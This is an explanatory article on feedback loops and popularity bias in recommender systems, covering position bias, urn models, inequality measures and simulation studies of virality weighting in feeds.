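# Feedback loops and popularity bias in recommender systems

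## What are popularity signals and popularity bias?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order. An item can be, for example, a post, a video, a song or a pair of shoes. Shops, streaming services and social networks rely on these systems because their catalogues are too large to browse. Many systems order items using a popularity signal, which is a number that summarizes how a large group of users has engaged with an item. Engagement means the reactions a platform records, such as clicks, likes, watch time and purchases.

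A popularity signal can reinforce itself. The system shows an item with a lot of engagement more often, and this extra exposure produces more engagement, which raises the signal again. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. They use the term popularity bias when popular items get more exposure than users' preferences or the items' quality would justify. Interest in the problem has grown quickly. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 123 papers, about 70% of them from the preceding five years.

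### One video's path through a feed

Before a system can rank a short video posted a minute ago for a user, the video has to enter a pool of candidates. X (2026), formerly Twitter, released code for its For You feed in May that shows the steps. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from the rest of the network that resemble what the user has engaged with. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

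The system then scores each post. A machine-learning model estimates the probability of 15 reactions, including a like, a reply, a share, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks and reports, and adds up the results. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, it sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

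The video appears at some position, and the user watches it, likes it or scrolls past. The platform records what happened, and this record can change the video's next score. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong et al., 2020) divides the cycle into collection (users produce data), learning (a model fits the data) and serving (the model's output reaches users, who then produce more data).

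Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways a post can spread: by subscription, to the people who follow its author; through a network of users who pass it on; and by algorithm. Platforms mix all three, but the algorithm now dominates on some of the largest. In November 2025, a US judge found that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content, SpaceDaily reported. The same ruling, excerpted in Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout with FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*, describes users who scroll through recommended content and then send some of it to friends in private messages.

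The two routes are hard to distinguish in data. People can find a video through a friend's message instead of the ranking, and their likes then count in the video's favour when the system next ranks it. On its own, a sudden burst of likes is therefore weak evidence that the ranking caused it.

### How a score mixes the crowd with the individual

The simplest popularity signal is a count that is the same for every user, such as a video's number of likes this week. Collaborative filtering instead predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of a viewer, Peter, who likes three films. The system finds three other people who liked the same films. All three also liked *Forrest Gump* and two liked *Pulp Fiction*, so the system recommends *Forrest Gump* first. If a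 million people with quite different tastes loved some other film, a shared count would put it at the top of Peter's list, but collaborative filtering would not use their likes. A system can also use only the user's own history, such as what Peter has watched, liked or abandoned after ten seconds.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, combine the shared count with the user's own history in a formula simple enough to work through by hand. It belongs to a simulation, not to a live platform. For each user and each item the score is

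P = (1 − ω) × (A + B)/2 + ω × C

A is the user's like rate for the item, the number of times they liked it divided by the number of times the system showed it to them. The system can show a user the same item repeatedly because an "item" in the model stands for any video with a given stance on a topic. B rises from near 0 to near 1 as the user tends to watch more of the item, most steeply at around a quarter of its length. C is the popularity signal, the item's share of all the likes that users gave during the last δ time steps, which are the signal's memory window. The virality weight, ω, is the share of the score that comes from the popularity signal rather than the individual's history.

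For example, a user might have a strong record with item X (A = 0.6, B = 0.8), which has only 5% of recent likes, and be lukewarm about item Y (A = 0.3, B = 0.5), which has 45% of them. With a virality weight of 0.2, X scores 0.57 and Y scores 0.41. Raising the weight to 0.5 reverses the order, with 0.375 for X and 0.425 for Y, even though nothing about the user has changed. The order switches at a weight of about 0.43.

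The simulated system draws an item at random, with a probability proportional to e^(αP), where P is the item's score. A larger α favours high scores more strongly. At α = 14, one of the values that Davidson and Ye try, Y's lead of 0.05 makes it about twice as likely as X to appear.

Davidson and Ye call C the collaborative-filtering part of their model, but C has the same value for every user. The term more usually describes cases like Peter's, where the result depends on the user. The difference matters because a shared count can promote the same item to all users at once.

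X's published formula, by contrast, contains only predicted reactions and has no separate term for an item's total likes. Popularity could still influence those predictions, because the model learns from users' past behavior, much of which involves popular items.

### Why engagement is not preference

In Davidson and Ye's formula, A divides likes by showings, but C does not. If two videos each please 10% of the people who see them, and the system shows one to 1,000 people and the other to 100, they get 100 likes and 10 likes. If those were all the likes on the platform, the popularity signal would be 0.91 for the first video and 0.09 for the second, although viewers like them equally well.

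An item that nobody sees cannot collect likes. Chen and colleagues call the resulting distortion exposure bias. When the data contain no reaction from a user to an item, the user may dislike it or may never have seen it, and the data alone don't show which. Chen and colleagues also describe conformity bias, in which people adjust their ratings towards those of others, so even a reaction from someone who saw the item may not reflect their opinion of it.

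Position bias is users' tendency to notice and click items near the top of a list, regardless of what the items are. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard model, in which a user clicks an item only if they see it and find it relevant. The chance of a click at place k is therefore the chance that the user looks at place k multiplied by the chance that the item is relevant. A common assumption is that the chance of looking is proportional to k^(−β), where β sets how severe the bias is. If β = 1 and every user looks at first place, only one in five looks at fifth place. An item in fifth place that is relevant to 30% of users then gets clicks from 6% of users, while an item in first place that is relevant to 10% gets clicks from 10%. Ranking the two by click rate alone would wrongly put the less relevant item first.

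To measure position bias on a real service, researchers have to separate an item's position from its merit, and the cleanest way is to shuffle the results. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports doing this on a site where customers look for professionals to hire. The bias was large and weakened down the page, but it was much smaller than the company had estimated from unshuffled data. Relying on those earlier estimates, the company had overcorrected for the bias by giving professionals in low positions too much credit for each contact they received.

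Clicks reflect both what users prefer and where items are placed, and a raw click count doesn't separate the two. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that higher positions drew more clicks even after recommendations were randomly shuffled, but that placing the most relevant recommendation in a position raised that position's click rate by 29% on average.

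De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor of what users want would concentrate attention, because a ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. If the top two videos have almost the same score, one still has to come second, and with β = 1, half as many people look at it as at the first.

### Competing definitions of popularity bias

Researchers have not settled on one definition of popularity bias. Under the definition Chen and colleagues adopt, a system is biased if it recommends popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant". Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that some authors instead count any emphasis on popular items as bias, and some apply the term to lopsided training data, before a system has recommended anything.

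Klimashevskaia and colleagues think the "warrant" version is hard to apply. For example, it is unclear whether a shop that recommends its best-sellers to everyone is exceeding what their popularity warrants. They propose using the term "popularity bias" only where the focus on popular items reduces the value of the system or harms someone involved, such as a user, a seller or the platform itself. An advantage of this definition is that best-seller lists don't automatically count as biased. However, it makes the bias harder to detect, because researchers have to observe effects on people, while most of the papers in the survey rely on offline calculations with existing datasets.

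*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines popularity bias in terms of users instead of items. A system is biased if it increasingly serves the majority, whose behaviour dominates the data, at the expense of users with niche tastes. In the paper's mathematical model, the biased outcome is that the niche users leave and the majority stays.

Most of the disagreement about popularity bias is over what to measure it against. If the standard is past engagement, a system that reproduces old inequalities counts as unbiased, even where earlier recommendations created them. Preference and quality are better standards, where quality means how well an item would do if people judged it without seeing others' choices or a popularity ranking. But both are much harder to observe, for the same reasons that engagement is an imperfect measure of them.

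### Measuring the bias on five videos

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec et al., 2026) groups existing measures of popularity bias by whether they capture how popular the recommended items are, how concentrated recommendations are on a few items, or how far recommendations depart from the individual user's taste for popular or obscure items.

A catalogue of five videos illustrates how the measures work. Videos A to E have 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 past likes. Of the system's next 100 recommendations, 60 are for A, 30 for B, 10 for C and none for D or E.

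Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends at least once. Here the system recommends three of the five videos, so coverage is 60%. Average recommendation popularity is the mean number of past likes across all recommendations, which is (60 × 50 + 30 × 25 + 10 × 15)/100 = 39.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality of exposure, from 0 when all items get the same amount to nearly 1 when a single item in a large catalogue gets everything. For n items sorted from least to most exposure, the exposure in place i is multiplied by 2i − n − 1, and the coefficient is the sum of these products divided by n times the total exposure. For example, if five items have exposures of 0, 0, 10, 30 and 60, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The products add up to 300, so the coefficient is 300 / (5 × 100) = 0.60.

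| How the system divides 100 recommendations (A, B, C, D, E) | Gini coefficient | Catalogue coverage | Average popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (20 each) | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| In proportion to past likes (50, 25, 15, 7, 3) | 0.45 | 100% | 34.1 |
| Tilted to the top (60, 30, 10, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 60% | 39 |
| Everything to A | 0.80 | 20% | 50 |
| Everything to E | 0.80 | 20% | 3 |

The last two rows show why one number is not enough. A system that shows everyone the least popular video is as unequal as one that shows everyone the most popular one, and only average popularity distinguishes them. With five items, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.80, so values from small and large catalogues are not directly comparable. Average popularity also depends on the formula used. The one that Schirmer and colleagues print counts each recommended video once, however often the system shows it, which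 would give 30 instead of 39. Changes within one study are therefore safer to interpret than levels across studies.

All of these figures are also averages over users. If someone has liked only D and E, the average popularity of the items in their history is 5, so recommending A, which has a popularity of 50, overshoots that average by 900%. The same recommendation exactly matches the history of someone who has liked only A. Schirmer and colleagues call this relative gap "popularity lift".

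### Skew from taste and skew from the system

Some inequality would exist without a recommender system, because some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised than others, and some songs appeal to more people. Klimashevskaia and colleagues call this pre-existing skew natural bias. If past likes measured taste exactly, the five videos would have a natural Gini coefficient of 0.45, and the system would have added the rise to 0.60. But on a running platform, earlier recommendations helped produce the past likes, so the system may also have caused part of the 0.45.

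Dzhoha and colleagues express the distinction as a formula. They rank items by popularity and assume that popularity falls exponentially down the ranking, at a rate λ without position bias and at a steeper rate λ′ with it. The extra skew is (λ′ − λ)/λ. For example, if λ = 0.10 and λ′ = 0.12, an item ten places further down has 37% as much engagement without position bias and 30% with it, and the extra skew is 20%.

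No platform with ranked lists can observe λ directly, but indirect evidence suggests that the gap exists. The online retailer Zalando, where Dzhoha and colleagues work, trained its ranking model to separate an item's position from its relevance. In a live test, the average popularity of the top six recommendations fell by 5.7%, and customer engagement did not change significantly.

*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) summarises a simulation study that compared four causes of popularity bias: unequal audience sizes, bias in the prediction model, position bias and the closed feedback loop. The study found that audience sizes and model bias contributed most. Dzhoha and colleagues call position bias the most prominent driver of the loop. These claims are compatible because the simulation covered popularity bias as a whole, including the large lead that an item with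 a naturally large audience has before any loop begins.

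## How can an early lead become permanent?

An item with a naturally large audience would lead under almost any system, so the effect of the feedback loop is easier to see between two equally good items. The simplest model of this case is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the colours stand for two equally good videos and the balls for likes, each new like goes to a video with a probability equal to its share of the likes so far.

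Suppose videos A and B start with one like each, and each new like goes to a video with probability equal to its share of the likes so far. The first new like is equally likely to go to either video. If A gets it, A has two of the three likes, so it gets the next one with probability 2/3 and, if it gets that too, the one after with probability 3/4. The chance that one video gets all three new likes is therefore 1/2, compared with 1/4 if each like were an independent coin toss.

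Suppose two equal videos start with one like each and video A gets the next three, so it leads four to one. A's expected final share of the likes is 80%, the same as its current share, because in this model the expected share stays constant as likes are added. The actual final share can be anything, but the probability that A leads in the long run is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

Those likes matter so much because they came early. If both videos already had 100 likes and A then got three in a row, A's expected final share would be 50.7%, and it would finish ahead only about 58% of the time. Each like moves the shares less than the one before, so the shares eventually settle at a level that depends mostly on the early likes. If each video starts with one like, A's final share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Someone who saw only one run, with A steady at 85% for months, could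 easily conclude that A was the better video.

### When a lead shrinks, freezes or grows

In the urn, a video with twice as many likes is twice as likely to get the next one. Users or rankings might respond more weakly than that, or more strongly. A common way to model this is to raise each count to a power p, so that if A has a likes and B has b, A gets the next like with probability

a^p / (a^p + b^p)

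Suppose item A has four likes for every one that item B has, and each item's chance of getting the next like is proportional to its number of likes raised to the power p. A holds 80% of the likes. With p = 0.5, its chance of getting the next like is 67%, which is below its share, so its share tends to fall. With p = 1, the chance equals its share. With p = 2, the chance is 94%, so its share tends to rise.

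Oliveira and Spencer describe the long-run outcomes in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*. When p is below 1, the two shares approach one half each, whatever happened early on. When p is 1, the shares settle at values that depend on early luck, as in the urn. When p is above 1, one video gets every new like from some moment on. This can happen very early. With p = 2, if A has four likes and B has one, there is about a 76% chance that B never gets another. Even if each video starts with one like, there is a 54% chance that one of them never gets a second.

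If p is between 1/2 and 1, one of the two videos eventually takes a permanent lead, although that lead shrinks towards zero as a proportion of all likes. The lead keeps changing hands forever only if p is 1/2 or less. A chart that sorts videos by likes could therefore show the same video in first place permanently, even when the two have nearly equal shares of the likes.

A monopoly can also form slowly. Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* examines how this happens when p is above 1. The chance that the eventual loser still holds, say, 40% of the likes after n likes falls only in proportion to n^(1−p). With p = 1.5, a hundred times as many likes make this only ten times less likely. But once a gap has opened among a large number of likes, it rarely closes. A video with 52% of them will very probably never drop to 51%.

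These theorems apply to a fixed set of equally good items whose likes never expire. They show which kinds of response to popularity make a lead permanent, but the value of p on any real platform has to be measured.

### How position feeds a lead

Users who never look at a like count can still reinforce it, because the count determines the order in which they see items. In *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) analysed a system that sorts links by total clicks. They used the standard model of position bias, in which a click depends only on a link's position and relevance, so click counts affect users only through the ranking.

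In a ranked list, even a one-click lead gives a video the full benefit of first place. If every user looks at first place and half of them also look at second, the top video gets two-thirds of the clicks between two equally relevant videos, and it keeps getting that share until chance reverses the order. In the urn, by contrast, a video with 1,001 likes against 1,000 has only a 50.02% chance of getting the next like.

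The same mechanism can protect a worse video. Suppose video A is relevant to 18% of users and video B to 30%. With A on top, 100 users produce on average 18 clicks for A and 15 for B. With B on top, they produce 30 for B and 9 for A. The video on top gains more clicks in both cases, so either order sustains itself. If the videos start level and the system breaks ties at random, A ends up permanently on top about 12% of the time. A one-click head start raises that chance to 29%, and a three-click head start raises it to 54%, making the worse video the more likely permanent winner. A gets 55% of all clicks when it is on top, compared with 23% when B is.

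This protection has a limit. If A were relevant to only 10% of users, B would collect more clicks than A even from second place, and would eventually pass it. Analytis and colleagues proved that, in general, the order eventually stops changing, and that it can stop only when each item earns more clicks than the item below it. If attention falls as one over the position, weak items are safest at the top, where attention is greatest. The item in second place has to be more than twice as relevant as the one in first to be sure of displacing it, while the item in tenth place needs to be only about 11% more relevant than the one in ninth.

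Analytis and colleagues conclude that when position matters a lot, worse links are likely to end up above better ones. They expect similar dynamics when a ranking mixes clicks with other information. Correcting the clicks for position might not remove the advantage entirely, because popularity sometimes makes an item more useful, as with a social networking app that a person's friends already use. The theorem assumes that no new items join the list, and it gives no upper limit on how long the order takes to settle.

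### A simulated network with random reactions

A feed is harder to analyze mathematically because new posts keep arriving and old ones disappear. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated a feed by running 1,000 software agents on an artificial social network for 60 days, in hourly steps. An active agent published a post 30% of the time, commented on one 50% of the time, and reacted to or shared one 20% of the time. Before commenting or reacting, it received a feed of ten posts and picked one at random.

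The posts did not differ in quality, and an agent was as likely to pick the tenth post in the feed as the first. Any inequality between posts therefore had to come from chance and from the rules that filled the feed. A post could appear there for only 72 hours after publication.

Morini and colleagues compared seven ranking rules. Four drew on posts from the whole network: newest first, most reactions first, and two kinds of collaborative filtering, one that matched users with similar likes and one that matched posts liked by the same users. Two rules filled 60% of the feed with posts from accounts the agent followed and the rest with posts from everyone. One of these sorted both parts by age, and the other sorted them by reactions. The last rule scored posts with a weighted sum that gave the most weight to recency and to whether the agent followed the author. They ran each rule ten times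 on a network with a few very well-connected accounts and ten times on one with evenly spread connections. The averages for the network with well-connected accounts were as follows.

| Ranking rule | Gini coefficient, posts | Posts shown at least once | Gini coefficient, creators | Creators shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 38.4% | 0.26 | 100% |
| Most reactions first | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.73 | 50.9% |
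| Collaborative filtering, similar users | 0.19 | 99.7% | 0.24 | 100% |
| Collaborative filtering, similar posts | 0.19 | 99.7% | 0.24 | 100% |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 0.57 | 93.3% | 0.33 | 100% |
| Followed accounts, most reactions first | 0.84 | 74.5% | 0.72 | 100% |
| Weighted sum | 0.46 | 97.8% | 0.42 | 100% |

Sorting by reactions left more than 98% of posts unseen, and almost half of the creators never had a post in anyone's feed. This happened because a post could collect reactions only while it was in the feed, and the feed showed only the ten posts with the most reactions. A new post with no reactions had to wait for a place to open, which happened mainly when an old post reached its 72-hour limit. Likes and dislikes both counted in a post's favour, so even a post that drew mostly dislikes could stay on top.

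Morini and colleagues measured how early the outcome was fixed by comparing the reactions a post had collected by a given age with the exposure it got afterwards. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when the two orders are unrelated and 1 when they match. Under popularity ranking, it reached 0.98 by the tenth hour and stayed close to 1 from about the twentieth. Most posts had no reactions and no later exposure, so the high correlation probably reflects the divide between those posts and the few that entered the feedback loop, more than a precise order among those few. A post that hadn't entered the loop in its first hours almost never did later.

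The chronological feed also hid most posts, but for a different reason. It had ten places and 1,000 agents were publishing, so newer posts pushed many older ones out before anyone saw them. But early reactions could not bring a post more exposure later, because it left the feed before reactions could build up. Bad luck also evened out across each creator's posts, so every creator got some exposure and inequality between creators was low.

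In a simulation by Morini and colleagues, collaborative filtering spread exposure almost evenly, and the correlation between early reactions and later exposure stayed below 0.02. They warn that this is not evidence that real collaborative filtering is free of popularity bias. Their agents reacted at random and the posts kept changing, so the method had no stable pattern of popularity to learn from. Other studies found that collaborative filtering amplifies popularity when it learns from real, lopsided data.

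The follower network affected which creators gained the most exposure. When posts from the whole network competed for the same ten places, the creators who did best under popularity ranking were not especially well connected. When the system instead ranked posts by reactions within each agent's followed accounts, more posts gained exposure, but it was almost as unequal between creators (a Gini coefficient of 0.72, against 0.73) and now went mainly to those with many connections. Compared with the chronological version of the same feed, creators with fewer than 30 connections gained almost nothing, while the best connected gained around 10,000 showings each. Luck still mattered, but well-connected creators had more opportunities to benefit from it. On the evenly connected network, the Gini coefficient for creators under this rule was only 0.43.

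The simulation is strong evidence that a ranking rule can create extreme inequality where there was none, but weak evidence about the amount of inequality on any real platform. Morini and colleagues note that they left out relevance, position bias, changing friendships, and ways of reaching a post outside the feed, such as shares from followed accounts. Some of these would probably weaken the feedback loop, though position bias would more likely strengthen it.

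### Monopoly, and what a little quality changes

Chance decides everything in the simulation because quality has no role. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, worked out what happens as quality gains a role. In their mathematical model, users choose among competing channels, and at each step the chance that a user engages with a given channel is

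a × N + b × S + c × Q

N is the share of the user's contacts who engaged with the channel at the last step, weighted by how much each contact influences the user. S is the popularity signal, the channel's share of all engagement at the last step. Q is the channel's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1.

When c is zero, quality has no influence, and one channel eventually gets all the engagement. If every user has just engaged only with channel A, then N and S are 1 for A and 0 for every other channel, so every user will engage with A again, forever. From any other state, a long enough run of luck leads to a monopoly like this, and because there is always another chance for such a run, one eventually happens. The theorem requires only that a and b are both above zero and that influence can travel, directly or through others, from any user to any other. Any channel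 that starts with at least one engaged user can gain the monopoly.

One channel ends up with the entire share even if the popularity weight b is arbitrarily small. This is surprising because in the Pólya urn, a proportional response to popularity lets the shares settle without producing a monopoly. The urn's signal includes every like since the beginning, so luck matters less and less over time. In this model, S covers only the latest step, so luck keeps changing the shares until all channels but one have reached zero.

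The theorem sets no limit on how long "eventually" can be. In one of the simulations, with 500 users, five channels and 90% of the weight on popularity, a single channel came to dominate within 1,500 steps.

A second theorem gives a channel's chance of winning as its initial support, weighted by the supporters' influence, plus a correction for the popularity signal's effect along the way. In an example from Ravazzi and colleagues, members of one community give 42% of their social attention to a second community, whose members give only 8% of theirs to the first. Winning over a tenth of the second, more influential community is then worth about five times as much at the start as winning over a tenth of the first, whatever their sizes. The popularity signal can weaken or even reverse this advantage because it counts every user equally.

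If quality has a small weight c, each user under a monopoly by A has a small chance of skipping A and a small chance of trying something else. No monopoly is then permanent, and over a long enough period each channel's average popularity doesn't depend on who led at the start. But that average can be a poor description of any particular month. When c is close to zero, some channel is in control nearly all of the time, but which one changes. The expected length of an unbroken monopoly is roughly proportional to 1/c, so dividing c by ten makes monopolies last about ten times as long.

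In the theorem, a monopoly means that every user engages with the same channel and no other. The more users there are, the more often at least one of them engages with a different channel. With a million users and a quality weight of 0.001, a perfect monopoly would not last a single step, although near-monopolies could last much longer. The simulations with 500 users and five channels are more informative about large audiences. With a quality weight of 0.8, better channels were more popular. With 0.1, channels of different quality had similar ranges of popularity, and in some runs a worse channel became very popular. With 0.01, each channel's popularity varied even more.

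Even a weight of 0.1 didn't reliably favour the best channel in a smaller simulation with 20 users and three channels, whose qualities were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Ravazzi and colleagues describe popularity as concentrating most often on the channel with quality 0.4, and next most often on the one with 0.1. They present this as popularity favouring quality, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

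The paper also tracks 21 French news channels on YouTube from June 2020 to July 2023, measuring each channel's weekly share of the group's views. The weekly shares fluctuated, but for most channels, including France Inter, Brut and BFMTV, the running average stabilized. Two channels, Le Parisien and Le HuffPost, had a lasting upward or downward trend, which the model does not cover because it keeps quality fixed.

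Ravazzi and colleagues claim little more than that the data are "consistent" with their model. Running averages settle whenever a series fluctuates around a stable level, so they would also settle if each channel had a loyal audience and there were no popularity signal. The researchers do not estimate the weights on friends, popularity and quality, or identify a period of near-monopoly followed by a switch, the pattern that would distinguish this model from simpler explanations.

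### Why fewer items can draw more clicks

Besides luck, connections or quality, an early lead can come from having few competitors of the same kind. Suppose half of a site's users want dog pictures and half want cat pictures, and the site has three dog pictures and 17 cat pictures. Out of 100 clicks, each dog picture gets about 17 and each cat picture about three. Ranking by clicks puts the three dog pictures on top, where they also attract people who would have been happy with either animal.

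In *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, Germano and Sobbrio (2018) modelled people searching for facts and found that a claim can get more clicks when fewer websites report it, which they called the "advantage of the fewer". In one case covered by their formulas, one of 20 websites reports a false claim, and 45% of readers lean towards the claim in advance. When choosing a site, these readers give a weight of 0.33 to agreeing with their own view and 0.67 to following what most sites report. The other readers never click the false site. Without ranking, the site would get 15% of all clicks, but popularity ranking raises its share to 38%. By the same equations, two false sites would get 29% between them, and three would get 14%. Additional false sites split the same demand, so each ranks lower and attracts fewer of the readers torn between their own view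 and the majority's.

The lone site can attract at most the 45% of readers who are open to it. The effect would vanish if readers cared only about agreement, or only about following the majority of sites, because rank could not sway them between the two sides. New sites could also enter and share the traffic, although Germano and Sobbrio expect established outlets to avoid dubious stories to protect their reputations.

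In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) proved that a class of items in an ordinary ranked list can draw more clicks in total when it has fewer items, and they tested this on people. In their model, equal numbers of users prefer each of two classes of items, and the rest are indifferent. Moving an item up one place multiplies its chance of a click by a fixed factor f, greater than 1. With M items in total, a class eventually draws more clicks if it has fewer than M/(1 + f) items than if it has more than fM/(1 + f). For 20 items and a factor of 1.22, this means a class gets more clicks with nine items or fewer than with 11 or more.

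Indifferent users cause the effect. With a factor of 1.22 and three dog pictures at the top of a list of 20, an indifferent user picks a dog about 83% of the time, compared with 17% when 17 dog pictures are listed below three cats. The proof assumes that committed users are a small minority, but in simulations the effect also appeared when only 20% of users were indifferent, and even when users who preferred the larger class outnumbered those who preferred the smaller one by seven to one.

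Germano and colleagues asked 786 people recruited online whether they were cat people, dog people or neither. 30% chose cat, 55% dog and 15% neither. Each participant then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons for cat and dog pictures, with three or four visible without scrolling, and clicked one. The picture appeared only after the click, so its quality could not affect the choice. The dog pictures started at the bottom. The researchers randomly divided participants into eight groups of about 100. In four groups, the list was re-sorted by clicks as people took part, while in the other four it kept its original order.

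| Dog pictures out of 20 | Clicks on dogs, list sorted by clicks | Clicks on dogs, fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53% | 44% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% |
| 3 | 71% | 27% |

In the fixed lists, three dog pictures drew fewer clicks than 17. Sorting by clicks reversed this, with three dog pictures drawing 71% of the clicks and 17 drawing 53%. However, eight dog pictures drew a larger share than three. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in who joined each group, as dog people made up 65% of the group with eight dog pictures and 55% of the group with three. When they fitted the model to the clicks and simulated groups with identical mixes of people, the dog pictures' share of clicks rose steadily as their number fell, from 47% with 17 to 75% with three.

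Each re-sorted list ran only once, which weakens the evidence. Everyone in a group saw an order shaped by earlier members, so a few early clicks could have swayed the whole group, and 100 people using one list provide less evidence than 100 people choosing independently. The Music Lab experiment (described in the section on experiments with people) dealt with this problem by running parallel copies of the same market. The fixed lists and the fitted model make luck a less likely explanation here, but they don't replace repeated runs.

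If the effect holds outside the laboratory, removing some of the sites that spread a false story could increase the total traffic to those that remain. Germano and colleagues raise this possibility for bans on "alternative" news sources. The increase depends on demand for such stories staying the same after the ban, and on the ranking counting clicks without adjusting for the number of sites of each kind. They suggest changing the ranking so that the weight given to an item's popularity doesn't depend on how many items of its kind there are.

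## How much weight on virality lets one item take over?

Sorting by popularity alone can lock in an early lead, but many platforms blend popularity with each user's own history. Davidson and Ye built their simulation to study that blend. It scores each item as P = (1 − ω) × (A + B)/2 + ω × C, where A and B come from the user's own likes and watch time, C is the item's share of everyone's recent likes, and ω is the virality weight. Users' opinions also change as they watch, so a winning item can change the tastes that affect later scores.

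### One step of the simulation

Each run has 500 users, and each user has an opinion on a single topic, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Opinions range from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete support). The items are k stances evenly spaced over the same range, so 11 stances would be −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1. At every step the system shows each user one item.

The user likes the item, dislikes it or does neither, depending on the distance d between their opinion and its stance. Each reaction has a payoff:

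- like: 0.5 + 0.5 cos(1.5d)
- dislike: 0.5 − 0.5 cos(1.5d)
- neither: 0.5 − 0.5 cos(3d)

The probability of a reaction is proportional to e^(9 × payoff). By this formula, a user likes an item at a distance of 0.5 about 97% of the time, one at a distance of 0.7 about half the time, and one at a distance of 1 just 2% of the time.

The fraction of the item that the user watches is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × opinion × stance))

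A user with an opinion of 0.6 watches 86% of an item that matches it exactly, 95% of an item at the extreme of 1, and 50% of a neutral item. Everyone watches half of a neutral item, however well it suits them, which Davidson and Ye list as a limitation. Watching then moves the user's opinion:

new opinion = 0.9 × [w × stance + (1 − w) × current opinion] + 0.1 × initial opinion

For the user at 0.6, one item at stance 1 moves the opinion to 0.94, and one neutral item moves it to 0.33. These are large shifts for one video. Davidson and Ye repeated all their simulations with less persuadable users, replacing 0.9 with 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.8.

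Finally, the system updates the user's like rate A and the item's share of recent likes C, and sets B to 0.5 + 0.5 tanh(5 × (average watch rate − 0.25)). It then recomputes P for every stance and draws the next stance with probability proportional to e^(αP).

If the user's opinion stayed at 0.6, the personal part of the score, (A + B)/2, would approach 0.997 for stance 1 and 0.888 for the neutral stance. The neutral stance can close this gap of 0.109 only by being more popular. At a virality weight of ω, its share of recent likes, C, must exceed that of stance 1 by 0.109 × (1 − ω)/ω. The required lead is 44 percentage points when ω is 0.2, 11 points when it is 0.5, and 3 points when it is 0.8.

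### The shift near 0.5

Davidson and Ye raised the virality weight ω from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, keeping the number of stances at 11, α at 7 and the memory window at five steps. They ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps per run, both for a population with mostly neutral opinions and for one already divided into two camps.

As the weight on virality (ω) rose from 0 to 0.5, likes and watch time fell, because some users began to receive items that were popular with others but further from their own views. From about 0.5, likes rose again, while the average watch rate approached 50%, the rate for a neutral item. From about 0.6, one stance at or near neutral dominated. Davidson and Ye also measured the top stance's share of all likes, and found that with any memory window longer than one step, no stance took over at weights below 0.5. Longer windows required a higher weight for a stance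 to take over.

The neutral item wins because many users find its stance acceptable. In the mostly neutral population, about four in five users start within 0.5 of that stance, so they almost always like the item. Fewer than one in four start within 0.5 of a stance of 0.8. The popularity signal also counts only likes, so the neutral item loses nothing in C when viewers leave halfway through.

### Why there is a threshold

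Davidson and Ye don't have a formula for when an item will go viral, and they name this as a problem for future work. The following calculation is not theirs, and it simplifies their model heavily. It assumes that all k items are equally likeable and that opinions stay fixed. A and B are then the same for every item and cancel out, so only popularity separates them. If one item leads with a share c of recent likes and the others split the rest equally, the leader's share is steady when

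ln(c/(1 − c)) + ln(k − 1) = αω(kc − 1)/(k − 1)

An even split, c = 1/k, always satisfies this equation. With k = 11 and α = 7, a state in which one item dominates exists only if ω is above about 0.67.

| Virality weight ω | Share of likes an item must pass to run away | Share at which it then settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no share is enough | none |
| 0.7 | 57% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 98% |
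| 1.0 | 24% | 99% |

Small leads fade even at ω = 1. Near an even split, one extra percentage point of likes raises an item's share of showings by αω/k points, which is at most 0.64 here. An item therefore needs a large head start to take over, and one hardly ever arises by chance. Five steps contain 2,500 recommendations, and if users like 80% of them, chance typically moves an item's share of likes by only 0.6 points from its expected 9%. Random differences mostly average out across 500 equally served users, whereas they determined the outcome in the Pólya urn.

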